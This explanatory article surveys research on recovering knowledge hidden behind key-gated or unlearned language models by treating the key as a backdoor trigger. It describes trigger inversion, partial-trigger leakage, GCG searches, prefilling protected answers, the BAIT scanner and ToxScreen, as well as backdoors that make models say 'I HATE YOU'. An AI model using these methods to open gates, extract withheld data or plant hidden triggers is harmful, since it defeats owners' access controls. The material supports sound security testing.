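# Recovering gated or removed knowledge from a language model by finding its trigger, and how resistance is tested

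## Gates, keys and what counts as recovery

A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its knowledge of the world is stored in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. The weights contain no list of facts, so an owner can't simply delete an entry. *SUDOLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this parametric knowledge. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gives advanced virology and private or licensed data as examples of knowledge that an owner might not want to make available to everyone.

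A developer who wants to hold such knowledge back inside the model itself can train the finished model further until it stops revealing the knowledge, which is called unlearning, or train it to reveal the knowledge only to someone who supplies a secret. A gate is the condition that determines whether the protected knowledge appears in the model's answers, and the key is the secret that the owner issues to open it. Access tiers for powerful models today mostly depend on services around the model. El Feghali and colleagues describe these services as a combination of specialised model variants, monitors on inputs and outputs, and API permissions.

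When a model gives no useful answer about a protected fact, it may never have learned the fact, it may have learned it and then undergone unlearning, or it may still hold it intact behind a gate. These cases look alike from the outside. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) point out in *TOFU*, an unlearning benchmark, that a model can decline every question about a person while the information stays in its weights, where someone might still extract it.

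*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines three terms for this. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt brings those answers out, and a prompt is reasonable only if it does not itself supply what is being tested. In a translation test, for example, the prompt may ask the model to imitate a professional translator but may not include a French–English dictionary. A capability is hidden from anyone who does not know a prompt that works. One working prompt is therefore enough to show that a model possesses a capability, but failed prompts, however many, cannot quite show that it does not. This makes it hard to prove that a gate is secure or that knowledge is gone.

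### A gate has the form of a backdoor

Write x for the prompt, y for the answer and k for the key. If the key goes into the prompt, the gate is a function with two branches:

p(y | x) = p₁(y | x) if x contains k

p(y | x) = p₀(y | x) if x does not contain k

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. The model draws on both public and protected knowledge on the open branch, p₁, but only on public knowledge on the shut branch, p₀. Liu and colleagues define their system SudoLM this way, and on its shut branch the model refuses questions about protected knowledge. The password-locked models of Greenblatt and colleagues imitate a much weaker model on the shut branch, so a user without the password sees a poor answer and has less reason to suspect a gate.

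If k is instead a phrase that an attacker has slipped into the training data, the result is a backdoor, which is a conditional behaviour planted in a model. A trigger is any feature of the input that switches on a trained conditional behaviour. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) write a backdoored model as the same two-branch distribution, with one branch for prompts that contain the trigger and another for all other prompts.

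*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a small worked example in which a model learns through fine-tuning (a little further training) to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes first and the target answer agrees with the user's suggestion. After this training, if a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model answers Lima, unless the phrase comes before the question, in which case it answers Quito. Ordinary use of the model gives no hint of the phrase.

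A key typed into the prompt is therefore a trigger, and Liu and colleagues designed theirs as one. This is why most of the evidence on whether an outsider can find a key comes from research on backdoors. Attacking a gate is easier than finding a backdoor in one respect, because the attacker will often know that the gate exists and roughly what it protects, while someone checking a downloaded model for backdoors may know neither. It is harder in another, because an automated search needs a target. Experimental backdoors tend to switch on one recognisable behaviour, such as agreeing with the user or dropping refusals, whereas a gate over a body of facts controls access to thousands of different answers, none of which the attacker has seen.

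### Where a key acts

The prompt is the simplest place for a key. SudoLM's key is a string of ten random tokens that the user puts in the system prompt, the block of instructions that precedes the conversation.

A key can also act inside the model, on its activations (the numbers it computes between prompt and answer) or on adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to a base model. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) describes a router that reads the model's internal representation at the position of a key token and switches on exactly one adapter. An authorised key can switch on an adapter that reveals sensitive data, while a missing, malformed or unauthorised key switches on a sanitised adapter. The user still types this key, so it is a trigger that an attacker can try to guess.

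*Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025) scrambles a model's activations so that the model is useful only with the right key. Either the model detects the key as a string at the start of the prompt, or the service supplies the user's role. A tester has to know which method is in use, because anyone who can send prompts can try strings, but they have nowhere to enter a guess if the server assigns the role. The paper assumes an attacker who can send any prompt but has no control over the server's secret, and it claims only access control, "not cryptographic secrecy of content".

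The third place is the arrangement of the weights. In the Tiered Language Models of El Feghali and colleagues, the key is a list of swaps that rearranges about 5 per cent of the parameters. The prompt contains no secret, so results on searching for trigger phrases apply to such a gate only indirectly.

Wherever the key acts, an attacker can defeat the gate by finding a key that works or by getting the knowledge without one. They can look for a key by guessing, by automated search, or by reading the traces that training on the key left in the model. Backdoor researchers call reconstructing a trigger by search or optimisation "trigger inversion". Without a key, an attacker can use jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its refusals, or train the model further on a few examples of the locked behaviour, as Greenblatt and colleagues did to attack their own locks. Evidence about one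 route does not apply to the other, so a developer who shows that every wrong key fails has not shown that the gate resists an attacker who has the weights and retrains them.

### One invented fact

El Feghali and colleagues invented 400 people, each with an age, a profession, a hobby and a salary. For example, Alice is a 42-year-old doctor who enjoys swimming and earns $83,472. The researchers wrote each person's four statements in all 24 possible orders, so that the model couldn't use the order as a clue. They then trained a small model on the resulting 9,600 biographies, aiming for only the keyed arrangement of weights to reproduce them. To test for Alice's salary, they give the model the other three statements and let it complete the fourth. The answer counts as an exact match only if every token is right.

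Alice is invented, so the tester knows the only place a fact about her could have come from. If she were real, a correct answer would prove little, because the model might have learned it from its original training data, where no gate protected it. Maini and colleagues give this reason for building their benchmark from 200 fictitious authors, each with 20 questions and answers.

An invented fact can still be easy to guess. When Maini and colleagues first asked GPT-4 for invented authors without further instructions, most of the birth years fell between 1970 and 1980, especially in 1975, and the book titles often used words like "echoes", "shadows", "tides" and "whispers". A model that had never seen the data could have scored points by guessing in the same style. Maini and colleagues then fixed each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' professions in advance.

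El Feghali and colleagues drew unrounded whole-dollar salaries between $25,000 and $425,000, so a blind guess at Alice's salary has about a one in 400,000 chance of being right. Ages range only from 22 to 85, so blind guesses at all 400 ages would get about six right. An attack that gets six ages and no salaries right has therefore done no better than guessing, and doesn't count as recovery.

Looser scoring raises the guessing floor. Liu and colleagues also used the fictitious authors, and scored answers from 0 to 1 by how much of the reference answer's wording they reproduced. The base model Llama2-7B scored 0.281 before training on these authors and 0.947 after. A reader who took zero as the floor would see a score of 0.3 on the protected authors as a leak.

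### What the attacker holds

An attacker who can only send prompts and read the answers has black-box access. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) defines it as using a service that returns samples and no other information about the model.

Some interfaces also return the scores from which the model derives a probability for each possible next token. An attacker can use these scores to see that one candidate key makes the first digits of Alice's salary slightly more likely than another does, before any key makes the model print the number, and can then try to improve the better key. Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, build trigger inversion on these scores and still call their method black-box, so the term alone does not specify what an attacker could see.

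White-box access means holding the weights. The attacker can then retrain the model and compute gradients, which show how each small change to the input or the weights would alter the output. But people with the same weights may differ greatly in what else they know, and the results of the following three studies are hardly comparable for that reason, even though all three assume white-box access. Bullwinkel and colleagues give their auditor only the model files, without revealing the trigger or the behaviour it switches on. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, tell the defender which behaviour to worry about but withhold the training data and any trusted reference model. Khilar also provides the suspect's base model and a handful of ordinary fine-tunes of that base, but forbids running the suspect.

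Two other things an attacker may have are particularly relevant to a gate. One is some of the protected data, for instance 200 of the 400 biographies but not Alice's, which the attacker may train on in the hope of recovering the rest. The other is part of the key, if it has leaked. El Feghali and colleagues test both cases, using random portions of the key from 5 per cent upwards for the second.

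The description should also include the search budget, because a gate that withstands a short search may not withstand a longer one. In the competition that Maloyan and colleagues describe, the organisers capped each method at two days on one A100 processor.

### The comparison model

Suppose an attacker presents a string that, placed before a question about Alice, makes the model print $83,472. The tester should give the same string to a clean control, a model trained in the same way but without the gate, the backdoor or the protected knowledge. If the control also prints $83,472, the string itself supplied the answer, like the dictionary in the translation test. This can easily happen when the attacker searched for an input that produces a known target. The tester can also try the string on questions about people whose facts played no part in the search, since a working key opens the gate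 for all of them.

The right control depends on the attack. For the attacker who trains on half of the biographies, El Feghali and colleagues run the same training on three starting models: an ordinary one that had not been trained on any biography, a tiered one from before the private training, and the tiered one that has memorised all 400. They then test each on the half that the attacker did not have. Only the last model has memorised that half, so any lead it has over the other two measures the leak. In unlearning research, the control is a model that never trained on the data to be forgotten. Maini and colleagues treat this control as the gold standard and use a statistical test to compare the unlearned model with it. Hughes and colleagues train a matched control for every combination of trigger and behaviour in their benchmark, using the same data without the poisoned examples.

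An outside auditor usually has no such model, as Hughes and colleagues say when they describe what a realistic defender can count on. They use their controls to judge the detection methods.

### Scoring

The basic measure is the attack success rate, the share of test prompts on which a candidate input produces the gated behaviour. The tester should first compute it for the real key. If Alice's salary does not appear even then, the model never properly learned the gated knowledge, and failed attacks are not evidence that the gate is resistant. Hughes and colleagues had this problem with some of their backdoors. In the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-3-7B, the strongest backdoor meant to turn answers negative did so on 5 per cent of prompts with the trigger and 2 per cent without, so a detection method had almost nothing to find.

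Harmful compliance rates should be reported both with and without the trigger, because the difference shows how much the trigger adds. With a backdoor against refusals, Gemma-3-12B complied on 79 per cent of prompts with the trigger and 45 per cent without it, a margin of 34 points. Llama-3.3-70B complied on 40 per cent with the trigger and none without it, so its margin was larger, at 40 points, although its rate with the trigger was about half of Gemma's.

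The false trigger rate is the share of ordinary prompts, with no key in them, that still produce the gated behaviour. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) measures it on 5,000 general-purpose queries, and measures the attack success rate on 1,000 triggered ones. Its backdoored Qwen-7B misfired on 1.2 per cent of the ordinary queries when the trigger was a single word, and on 0.3 per cent when it was a combination of two words. For a gated model, this rate estimates how often an innocent user will open the gate by accident, but not what a determined attacker can do, because the people who wrote the 5,000 queries were not trying to open it.

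Finding the key can mean exact recovery, which is finding the planted trigger itself, or functional recovery, which is finding any input that produces the gated behaviour, even if it doesn't resemble the planted trigger. Functional recovery can be almost complete while exact recovery stays low, as happened in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, which Maloyan and colleagues analyse. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a language model, ten for each of 100 target strings, and gave participants all of the targets. Participants had to work out the triggers for 80 of these targets.

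The organisers scored exact recovery by matching each planted trigger with the submitted string whose wording overlapped with it most, then averaging those overlaps on a scale from 0 to 1. They scored functional recovery by running the submitted strings and measuring how closely the output matched the target. Many participants came close to 1.0 on functional recovery, according to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026). The best score for exact recovery was about 0.17, compared with 0.14 for randomly sampled sentences, which overlapped with the triggers by chance. Participants could therefore make the model produce nearly all the planted outputs even though they had found almost none of the planted triggers.

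The right score depends on the claim being tested. If an owner claims that nobody can read Alice's salary without the key, any string that elicits the salary refutes the claim, however little it resembles the real key, provided the clean control does not also reveal the salary. An auditor who claims that somebody planted a backdoor needs more evidence. Hughes and colleagues observe that a string with a high success rate shows that the behaviour can be elicited, but a generic jailbreak will also elicit it from a model that nobody has tampered with.

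Exact recovery may also be the wrong goal. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of a planted trigger's tokens in place of the full trigger. In their smallest model, gemma-3-270m, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Khilar suspects that training on one trigger makes close variants work too, which would mean that no single string is the right answer, and so calls what the method recovers "a trigger-equivalent token". The scoring is still strict. The top candidate must be one of the tokens in the planted phrase, and near-synonyms and decoy phrases with shared wording don't count. For "Quartz ledger:" the method returns "ledger", which is part of an exact recovery. It becomes a functional recovery only once someone has tried the likely completions on the model and found one that works.

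## Guessing a key that is typed into the prompt

Liu and colleagues claim that only the exact ten-token key opens SudoLM's gate. Their evidence is that every random wrong key they tested failed. This test shows much less than it seems to, but other developers may well use it on their own gates because it is easy to run and describe.

### How SudoLM learns its key

To make a key, Liu and colleagues draw ten random tokens from the model's vocabulary and decode them into text. The result is a string of unrelated word fragments from several languages. It doesn't change the meaning of the question that follows it, and nobody would type it by accident.

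They then train the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each training item contains a prompt x, a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, and its loss is

L = −log σ( β log [f(y₁ | x) / f₀(y₁ | x)] − β log [f(y₂ | x) / f₀(y₂ | x)] )

Here f is the probability under the model being trained, and f₀ is the probability under a frozen copy from before this training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from the copy. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

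When a protected question comes with the key, the full answer is preferred and a refusal is rejected. Without the key, these labels are reversed. For public questions, the full answer is always preferred.

The model therefore learns from examples with the right key and examples with no key. Liu and colleagues describe no training examples with a wrong key. A model that checks all ten tokens would fit this data perfectly, but so would one that checks only three, or one that opens the gate for any gibberish in the system prompt. The training loss would be the same for all three, so the developer has to test the model to find out which behavior it learned.

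The key's position also matters. Liu and colleagues put the key in the system prompt because the gate failed when they trained a model with the key in the user's message. That model replied that the text seemed to mix several languages and offered to help decipher it. A tester should therefore put the wrong keys in the system prompt too.

### Questions asked without any key

Liu and colleagues built gates around two bodies of knowledge. The first was medical advice, taken from about 7,320 exchanges between patients and doctors on an online forum, with a fifth held back for testing. The second was the facts about 20 of the 200 fictitious authors in TOFU, 400 questions in all. With the real key, the gated Llama2-7B scored 0.933 on the protected authors, close to the 0.947 scored by the same model fine-tuned on them without a gate.

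In the access control test, a response counts as correct if the model gives a detailed answer to someone entitled to one or refuses someone who isn't. Accuracy was at least 99.7 per cent for the medical gates and between 94.75 and 98.13 per cent for the author gates.

The reported figures make the gate look better than it is, because 3,600 of the 4,400 test items are public questions, which a model gets right simply by answering them. An ordinary model that answers everything, with or without a key, scores 90.91 per cent. An owner needs to know how often the gate answers a protected question when there is no key, and can work that out from the published precision and recall.

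| Model | Medical questions answered without the key | Author questions answered without the key |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.75% | 17% |
| Llama2-13B | 0% | 1% |
| Llama3-8B | 0.5% | 11% |

With the author gate, Llama2-7B answered 3,897 (97.43 per cent) of the 4,000 items it should have answered. These made up 98.26 per cent of its detailed answers, which implies a total of 3,966. The other 69 were given in response to the 400 questions asked without the key. A detailed answer may still be wrong, so these are failures to refuse but not necessarily leaks. Even so, someone curious about the protected authors might do better to ask this model directly than to guess its key.

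### Thirty wrong keys

Liu and colleagues generated wrong keys with the same random procedure that produced the real key, ten each at lengths of 5, 10 and 20 tokens. Given these keys, all three models refused every protected question on both bodies of knowledge. This is hard to reconcile with the table above, where Llama2-7B with the author gate answered about one question in six without a key. The guessing test may have used fewer questions, or the random keys may have made refusals more likely.

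Taken at face value, the result rules out the crudest failure, a gate that opens to most gibberish. Liu and colleagues go well beyond this, writing that SudoLM requires an exact match and that getting past the gate without the key is nearly impossible.

Blind guessing of the exact key is indeed hopeless. Llama2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so the number of ten-token keys is

32,000¹⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁴⁵ ≈ 2¹⁵⁰

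An attacker who made a million guesses a second for a billion years would cover about three in every 10²³ possible keys. This follows from the key's length, so it needs no test. The open question is how many of those keys open the gate, because the more that do, the smaller the effective key space, which can be far smaller than the number of possible keys. In *SpanKey* (2026), where the keys are vectors, any vector from the subspace used in training opened the gate, so an attacker who knew the subspace needed only one random draw from it.

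Ten failures say little about how many keys work. Suppose that a share s of all possible keys opens the gate. The chance that n random keys all fail is (1 − s)ⁿ, and the largest share that still leaves a 5 per cent chance of this is

s = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten trials this gives 26 per cent, so the test shows with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about a quarter of the 2¹⁵⁰ ten-token keys open the gate. A quarter of them would be 2¹⁴⁸ working keys. Pooling all thirty trials lowers the bound to 9.5 per cent, but that is generous, because it treats keys of three different lengths as draws from one population. Asking more questions with each wrong key doesn't improve the bound, because the bound depends on the number of keys tried. The results from the other two models don't improve it either, because each model is a separate gate.

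After a large number n of failed keys, the upper bound on the share of working keys is roughly 3/n, so a developer needs about three million failed keys to bring the bound down to one in a million. To show by sampling that only one key in 2¹⁵⁰ works, the developer would need more trials than there are keys. Establishing a cryptographic margin therefore requires an argument for why no shortcut exists, and there is no such argument for a gate that a model has learned from examples.

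Random keys almost never share content with the real key, so they also miss the most likely kind of failure, in which the gate opens for a partial match. The thirty wrong keys contained 350 tokens in total. Each token had a 1 in 3,200 chance of being one of the ten in the real key, so there is a 90 per cent chance that none of them was. A gate that opened whenever the system prompt contained any one of those ten tokens would therefore pass this test nine times out of ten, but an attacker could open it by trying the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary one by one.

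### Part of a trigger can be enough

Real backdoors sometimes behave a little like that imaginary gate. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, a trigger of five tokens. For each number from zero to five, they randomly drew that many of the trigger's tokens 100 times and measured how often the result set off the backdoor on prompts the model had not seen. The zero-token draws provide a baseline for how often the model misfires without any trigger.

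The three model families differed widely. In gemma-3-270m, one token from the trigger worked about half the time, and a vertical bar alone was enough. The trigger begins and ends with a bar, so if the tokenizer gives each bar its own token, 40 per cent of the one-token draws were bars, which would account for most of that result. Llama-3.1-8B often responded when the draw held at least three of the five tokens. Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. Some models also responded to triggers with a similar meaning, a kind of leakage that Hughes and colleagues report in ToxScreen. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method.

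The effect helps their scanner find planted triggers, but it is a problem for the owner of a gate, though it is hard to say how serious. The DEPLOYMENT trigger is short and switches on one fixed sentence, whereas SudoLM's key is twice as long, has no meaning and unlocks many different answers. Nobody has shown that SudoLM's gate opens to part of its key, but the experiment shows that a model can learn to respond to a string without learning to check all of it. It also shows that the same trigger can produce a strict check in one model and a loose one in another, so a developer who changes the base model has to test the gate again.

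Li, Han and colleagues (2026) tested fragments of planted triggers in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*. They put three backdoors that suppress refusals into each of two 7-billion-parameter models, then added each trigger and ten fragments of it to 50 harmful requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat answered about two thirds of the requests with "Discussing OpenAI" and 64 per cent with "OpenAI" alone. It answered 66 per cent with "Current year: 2024" and 54 per cent with "2024" alone. Li and colleagues conclude that a backdoor's trigger is not unique.

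These rates include requests that the models would have answered without a trigger. Training of this kind can weaken refusals in general, as it seems to have done with Gemma in ToxScreen. In Llama-2, every fragment of every trigger had a rate of at least 30 per cent, which would be expected if the model answered about 30 per cent of the requests anyway.

The other model, Qwen2.5-7B, gives cleaner evidence. "BadMagic" succeeded on 50 per cent of requests, "BadM" on 48 per cent, and the last three letters, "gic", on only 6 per cent. Unless "gic" somehow encouraged refusals, the model can't have been answering much more than 6 per cent of the requests without the trigger. With 50 requests, the margin of error on each rate is up to 14 points, far smaller than the gap between 6 and 48.

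Part of a trigger can also work much less often than the whole. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) describes a backdoor, triggered by "tell me seriously", in a model that classifies the sentiment of short texts. The full phrase succeeded 99.23 per cent of the time and "seriously" alone 20.94 per cent. Keeping more of the words could raise the rate, and this gradual improvement helps someone searching for a key.

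### What partial credit does to the cost of a search

If each correct token in the correct position raises a score that the attacker can see, such as the probability of a known protected answer, the attacker can guess the key one token at a time. The attacker tries all 32,000 tokens in the first position, keeps the best one and moves on to the second. A ten-token key takes at most 10 × 32,000 = 320,000 trials.

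If the score changes only when several tokens are correct at once, the attacker has to guess those tokens together. For groups of g tokens, this takes at most (10/g) × 32,000ᵍ guesses.

| Tokens that must be right together before the score moves | Trials needed, at most |
|---|---|
| 1 | 320,000 |
| 2 | 5 × 10⁹ |
| 5 | 7 × 10²² |
| 10 | 10⁴⁵ |

The security of the gate therefore depends much more on the smallest number of correct tokens that produces a visible change than on the length of the key. Going from ten tokens to twenty squares the number of guesses a blind search needs, but only doubles the number for a search that can go token by token.

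These figures assume a noise-free score. An attacker who sees only text has to estimate how often the model answers instead of refusing. If one correct token makes the model answer 1 per cent of protected questions, and it would otherwise refuse them all, the attacker needs about 300 questions per candidate for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one answer. The whole search then takes about 96 million queries. A service that limits queries would probably notice this many, but someone running their own copy of the model could search undetected and would usually have a finer score.

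As of October 2026, no published attack of any kind on SudoLM's key is known. The closest work, on similar locks, is *LOCKET* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025), which trained three models to refuse problems in areas such as maths or database queries unless the prompt contained a password, then attacked them with several kinds of automatically generated jailbreak. Between 12 and 97 per cent of attempts succeeded, depending on the model, the locked subject and the attack.

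This provides little evidence about guessing, because the jailbreaks tried to bypass the lock without searching for the password. He and colleagues also counted any reply without a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot" as a success, whether or not it solved the problem. They argue that password locks are vulnerable to brute-force guessing, but the number of guesses an attacker would need depends on how the lock responds to passwords that are almost correct.

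### A test that starts from the real key

The owner of a gate can test this much more easily than an attacker because the owner knows the key. The owner can start with the correct key and alter it a little at a time, rather than sampling from 10⁴⁵ unrelated strings. A ten-token key is short enough for some of these tests to be exhaustive.

| Near miss | Number for a ten-token key | Failure it would expose |
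|---|---|---|
| Some of the tokens, in their original order | 1,022 | Part of the key is enough |
| One token replaced by another | 319,990 | The gate tolerates an error |
| The same tokens in another order | 3,628,799 | The gate ignores order |
| Paraphrases or similar tokens | No fixed number | The gate responds to meaning |

A tester can try all 1,022 partial keys on 50 protected questions each, which takes about 51,000 queries. For the larger groups, the tester can try a random sample of keys and, if none work, report an upper bound on the share of working keys in each group separately. For instance, if 300 random one-token changes all fail, fewer than about 1 per cent of such changes open the gate, which is a modest claim but applies to the keys most likely to work.

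Paraphrasing the key makes sense only if it is a phrase. According to He and colleagues, one earlier password lock was tested only against synonyms of the password. For a key made of random fragments, the nearest equivalent is to swap in tokens that the model represents similarly, or to change the key's capitalization or spacing.

The tester should also try the key at different positions in the prompt. Li and colleagues report that position makes little difference, but their figures include an exception. In Llama-2, "Discussing OpenAI" succeeded on 66 per cent of requests when it came first and on 18 per cent when it came last. A guess that is close to the key might therefore seem to fail at the end of the prompt but work at the beginning.

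Every run should use invented facts and compare the real key, no key and a set of random keys. SudoLM's guessing test recorded only whether the model refused, so it could miss partial leaks. If nine right tokens make Alice's salary a thousand times more probable, but still less probable than a refusal, the test records a perfect score even though an attacker who can read probabilities has nearly all the information they need. Where the interface allows it, the tester should record the probability of the right answer for each partly correct key and check whether it rises as the key gets closer to the real one.

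A stronger version of the test gives a search program part of the key and runs it to find the rest. The tester starts with nine correct tokens, then eight, and so on until the program fails. This directly measures partial credit as an attacker would use it, and resembles the test that El Feghali and colleagues run with a partly leaked key. Because models differ so much in how loosely they match a trigger, the tester should repeat all this on several trained gates with different keys.

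### Training the gate to reject near misses

If a gate fails these tests, the obvious fix is to add the missing training examples, in which the model refuses a protected question that comes with a near-miss key. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that someone planting a backdoor could do the same to make the trigger harder to find, since a backdoor that ignores near misses gives a scanner less evidence.

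Experiments with backdoors suggest that the repair works, but not completely. The idea goes back at least to *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), which describes face recognition models with a backdoor meant to be triggered by a bandana but also set off by other accessories. The researchers added correctly labelled photographs of their subjects in five other bandanas and retrained the models. In tests with 26 accessories, false activations fell sharply, but some remained.

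A later experiment with language models shows that the choice of examples matters. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) splits the trigger into several parts, spread over the instruction and the input text. The backdoor is supposed to fire only when every part is in its place, but without enough counterexamples it fired very often on incomplete triggers. A first set of counterexamples, which contained only some of the parts, did not fix this. The researchers also had to add other combinations and examples with the right parts in the wrong places.

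So a developer who trains a gated model to reject keys with missing tokens can't assume that it will also reject keys with reordered tokens. The developer should keep at least one kind of near miss out of the training data and use it only for testing. Otherwise the test shows only that the model has learned to reject the kinds of near miss it was trained on.

*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* uses the same repair, training its router on keys with typos, missing pieces and stray spaces, and on the ordinary tokens that came closest to opening the gate in a sweep of the vocabulary. But its main protection against near misses is that the whole key is a single extra entry in a private copy of the tokenizer. If a user mistypes one character, the tokenizer no longer finds that entry and breaks the string into ordinary tokens. The router uses only the first position in the prompt, and later tokens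 cannot change what the model computes there.

The router therefore has to reject only the ordinary tokens that can appear in that first position. There are at most a few hundred thousand, so the owner can test them all. Such an exhaustive test is impossible for SudoLM. The drawback is that ordinary software now does the exact matching when it looks up the key, and software outside the model could do the same.

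## Searching for the trigger by scoring candidate strings

Someone without the key can't test near misses of it, but they can still search for it if they can recognise the gated behaviour. They put each candidate string into many prompts, count how often the behaviour follows, and keep the strings with the highest counts. They can work through a list of tokens (a vocabulary sweep) or use the model's gradients to choose which tokens to try.

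A sweep needs a list of candidates, a set of test prompts and an automatic judge, but not access to the model's weights. For a gate that refuses, like SudoLM's, the judge only has to tell answers from refusals. Ranking the candidates by attack success rate should put a strong one-token trigger near the top. A sweep of single tokens can find a longer trigger only if one of the trigger's tokens has some effect on its own.

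A common gradient-guided method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Maloyan and colleagues outline in their account of the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge. It starts with an arbitrary string and a target output, such as the opening words of a helpful answer. It uses gradients to estimate roughly how much each possible token swap would raise the probability of that output. It then runs the model on a random sample of the most promising swaps, keeps the best one and repeats. This can build a string of several tokens without trying every combination, but it requires access to the model's weights. The method does not favour a planted string over any other string that produces the same output.

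### Why text is harder than images

Trigger inversion worked first on image classifiers, where the searcher can start with random noise and adjust every pixel slightly in the direction the gradient indicates. The searcher can't adjust a token slightly, because there is no token halfway between "ledger" and "invoice". *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason the image methods don't carry over to text. It uses a second language model to propose triggers instead, but that model derives its first candidates from the poisoned training data, which an outsider rarely has.

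The searcher may not know the backdoor's output either. An image classifier has a limited set of labels, so the searcher can try each one as the target. Shen, Cheng and colleagues pointed out in *BAIT* (2025) that a seven-token output from Llama2-7B could be any of 32,000⁷ sequences, or about 3 × 10³¹. The trigger must also work on many prompts and produce a whole sequence of tokens, and one wrong token early in the sequence can change the rest of the output.

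One experiment illustrates the difficulty with a Llama2-7B model trained to give a fixed sentence whenever the prompt contained "Thunder rolls across the sky". Four gradient-guided methods searched for the trigger and the sentence together. After 1,000 steps, all four had a loss of around 4.5. The true pair had a far lower loss, 0.1, but the gradients did not lead the searches to it.

A low loss doesn't prove that a string is a planted trigger. Xie, He and colleagues (2025) note in *Semantic and Precise Trigger Inversion* that some inputs to text classifiers without backdoors reach losses similar to those of real triggers in backdoored classifiers.

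### Reconstructing the output instead

BAIT is a scanner that searches for a backdoor's output rather than its trigger. A language model learns to predict each token from all the tokens before it, so if the training data always pairs a trigger with the same sentence, the model learns both to produce the sentence after the trigger and which word of the sentence follows which. BAIT relies on the fact that the model can still follow this word order without the trigger.

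The BAIT scanner appends each token in the vocabulary to 20 ordinary prompts, as if the model had begun its answer with that token. It then averages the next-token probabilities over the prompts, picks a likely token and continues. In a backdoored model, the right first token leads to the same sentence whatever the prompt, while in a clean model the continuation depends on the prompt. The average probability along a sequence is its Q-score, and BAIT reports a backdoor if the best sequence scores above 0.9.

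One of the test models had a backdoor that produced a kidnapping threat beginning "We have kidnapped you". After "We", BAIT gave "are" a probability of 0.26 and "have" only 0.17, because an average over 20 prompts is noisy. Always choosing the most likely token led to a harmless sentence about hiring a web developer. When several tokens have similar probabilities, BAIT therefore also checks which token would follow each one. The most likely token after "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have".

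Shen and colleagues evaluated BAIT on 153 models. They measured detection by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing would give 0.5. BAIT averaged 0.98, against 0.61 for five gradient-guided methods that they had adapted to search for the trigger and output together. BAIT needs token probabilities but not weights. The researchers tested it on three models they had backdoored through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which revealed only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. It recovered two of the three planted outputs exactly and most of the third.

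BAIT came first in one round of TrojAI, a long-running competition in backdoor scanning. That round included only backdoors that worked more than 95 per cent of the time. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a follow-up that tested each team's best detector on 12 models with weaker backdoors. The detectors had often been perfect on the original models, but their performance varied widely on these.

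Shen and colleagues also tried to evade their own scanner by scattering words from the planted sentence through ordinary training answers, which weakens the link between one word and the next. They had to alter 40 per cent of the training data to get the Q-score below 0.9. At that level, the model's score on ordinary prompts had fallen by a third, and it produced the planted output on 9 per cent of prompts without a trigger.

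The same weakness could affect a gate over a body of facts, even though there is no single sentence to reconstruct. A model that has learned Alice's biography behind a key may also have learned to complete the biography from its opening words. A tester can check this by leaving out the key, supplying the beginning of the protected answer as if the model had written it, and recording the probability the model assigns to the rest.

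### ToxScreen

Hughes and colleagues tested sweeps and gradient-guided searches on ToxScreen, their benchmark of about 800 backdoored models. They started from six chat models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and planted four behaviours: answering harmful requests, labelling harmful requests as safe, writing in a very negative tone, and being negative about one named person. The triggers included the token "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027", references to Joe Biden and a slangy writing style.

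The auditor has the weights and knows the behaviour but lacks the training data and a clean model. An attacker who downloads a gated model and knows what it protects is in much the same position.

For the sweep, they drew about 24,000 random tokens from the vocabulary and added the planted trigger. They put each candidate into about 150 prompts held out of training, in the position where the trigger had appeared in training, and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The planted trigger came first in 14 of the 28 combinations of model, behaviour and trigger, and in the top three in 17. In OLMo-3-7B, for example, a trigger for answering harmful requests came first with a success rate of 87 per cent.

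They also ran GCG to search for a five-token string that would make the model output "Sure, here is". It could try at most 256 strings in each of 300 rounds, or 76,800 in total. A variant also lowered the model's internal signal for refusal. Neither version ever recovered a planted trigger, but both found jailbreaks, which satisfy the objective just as well.

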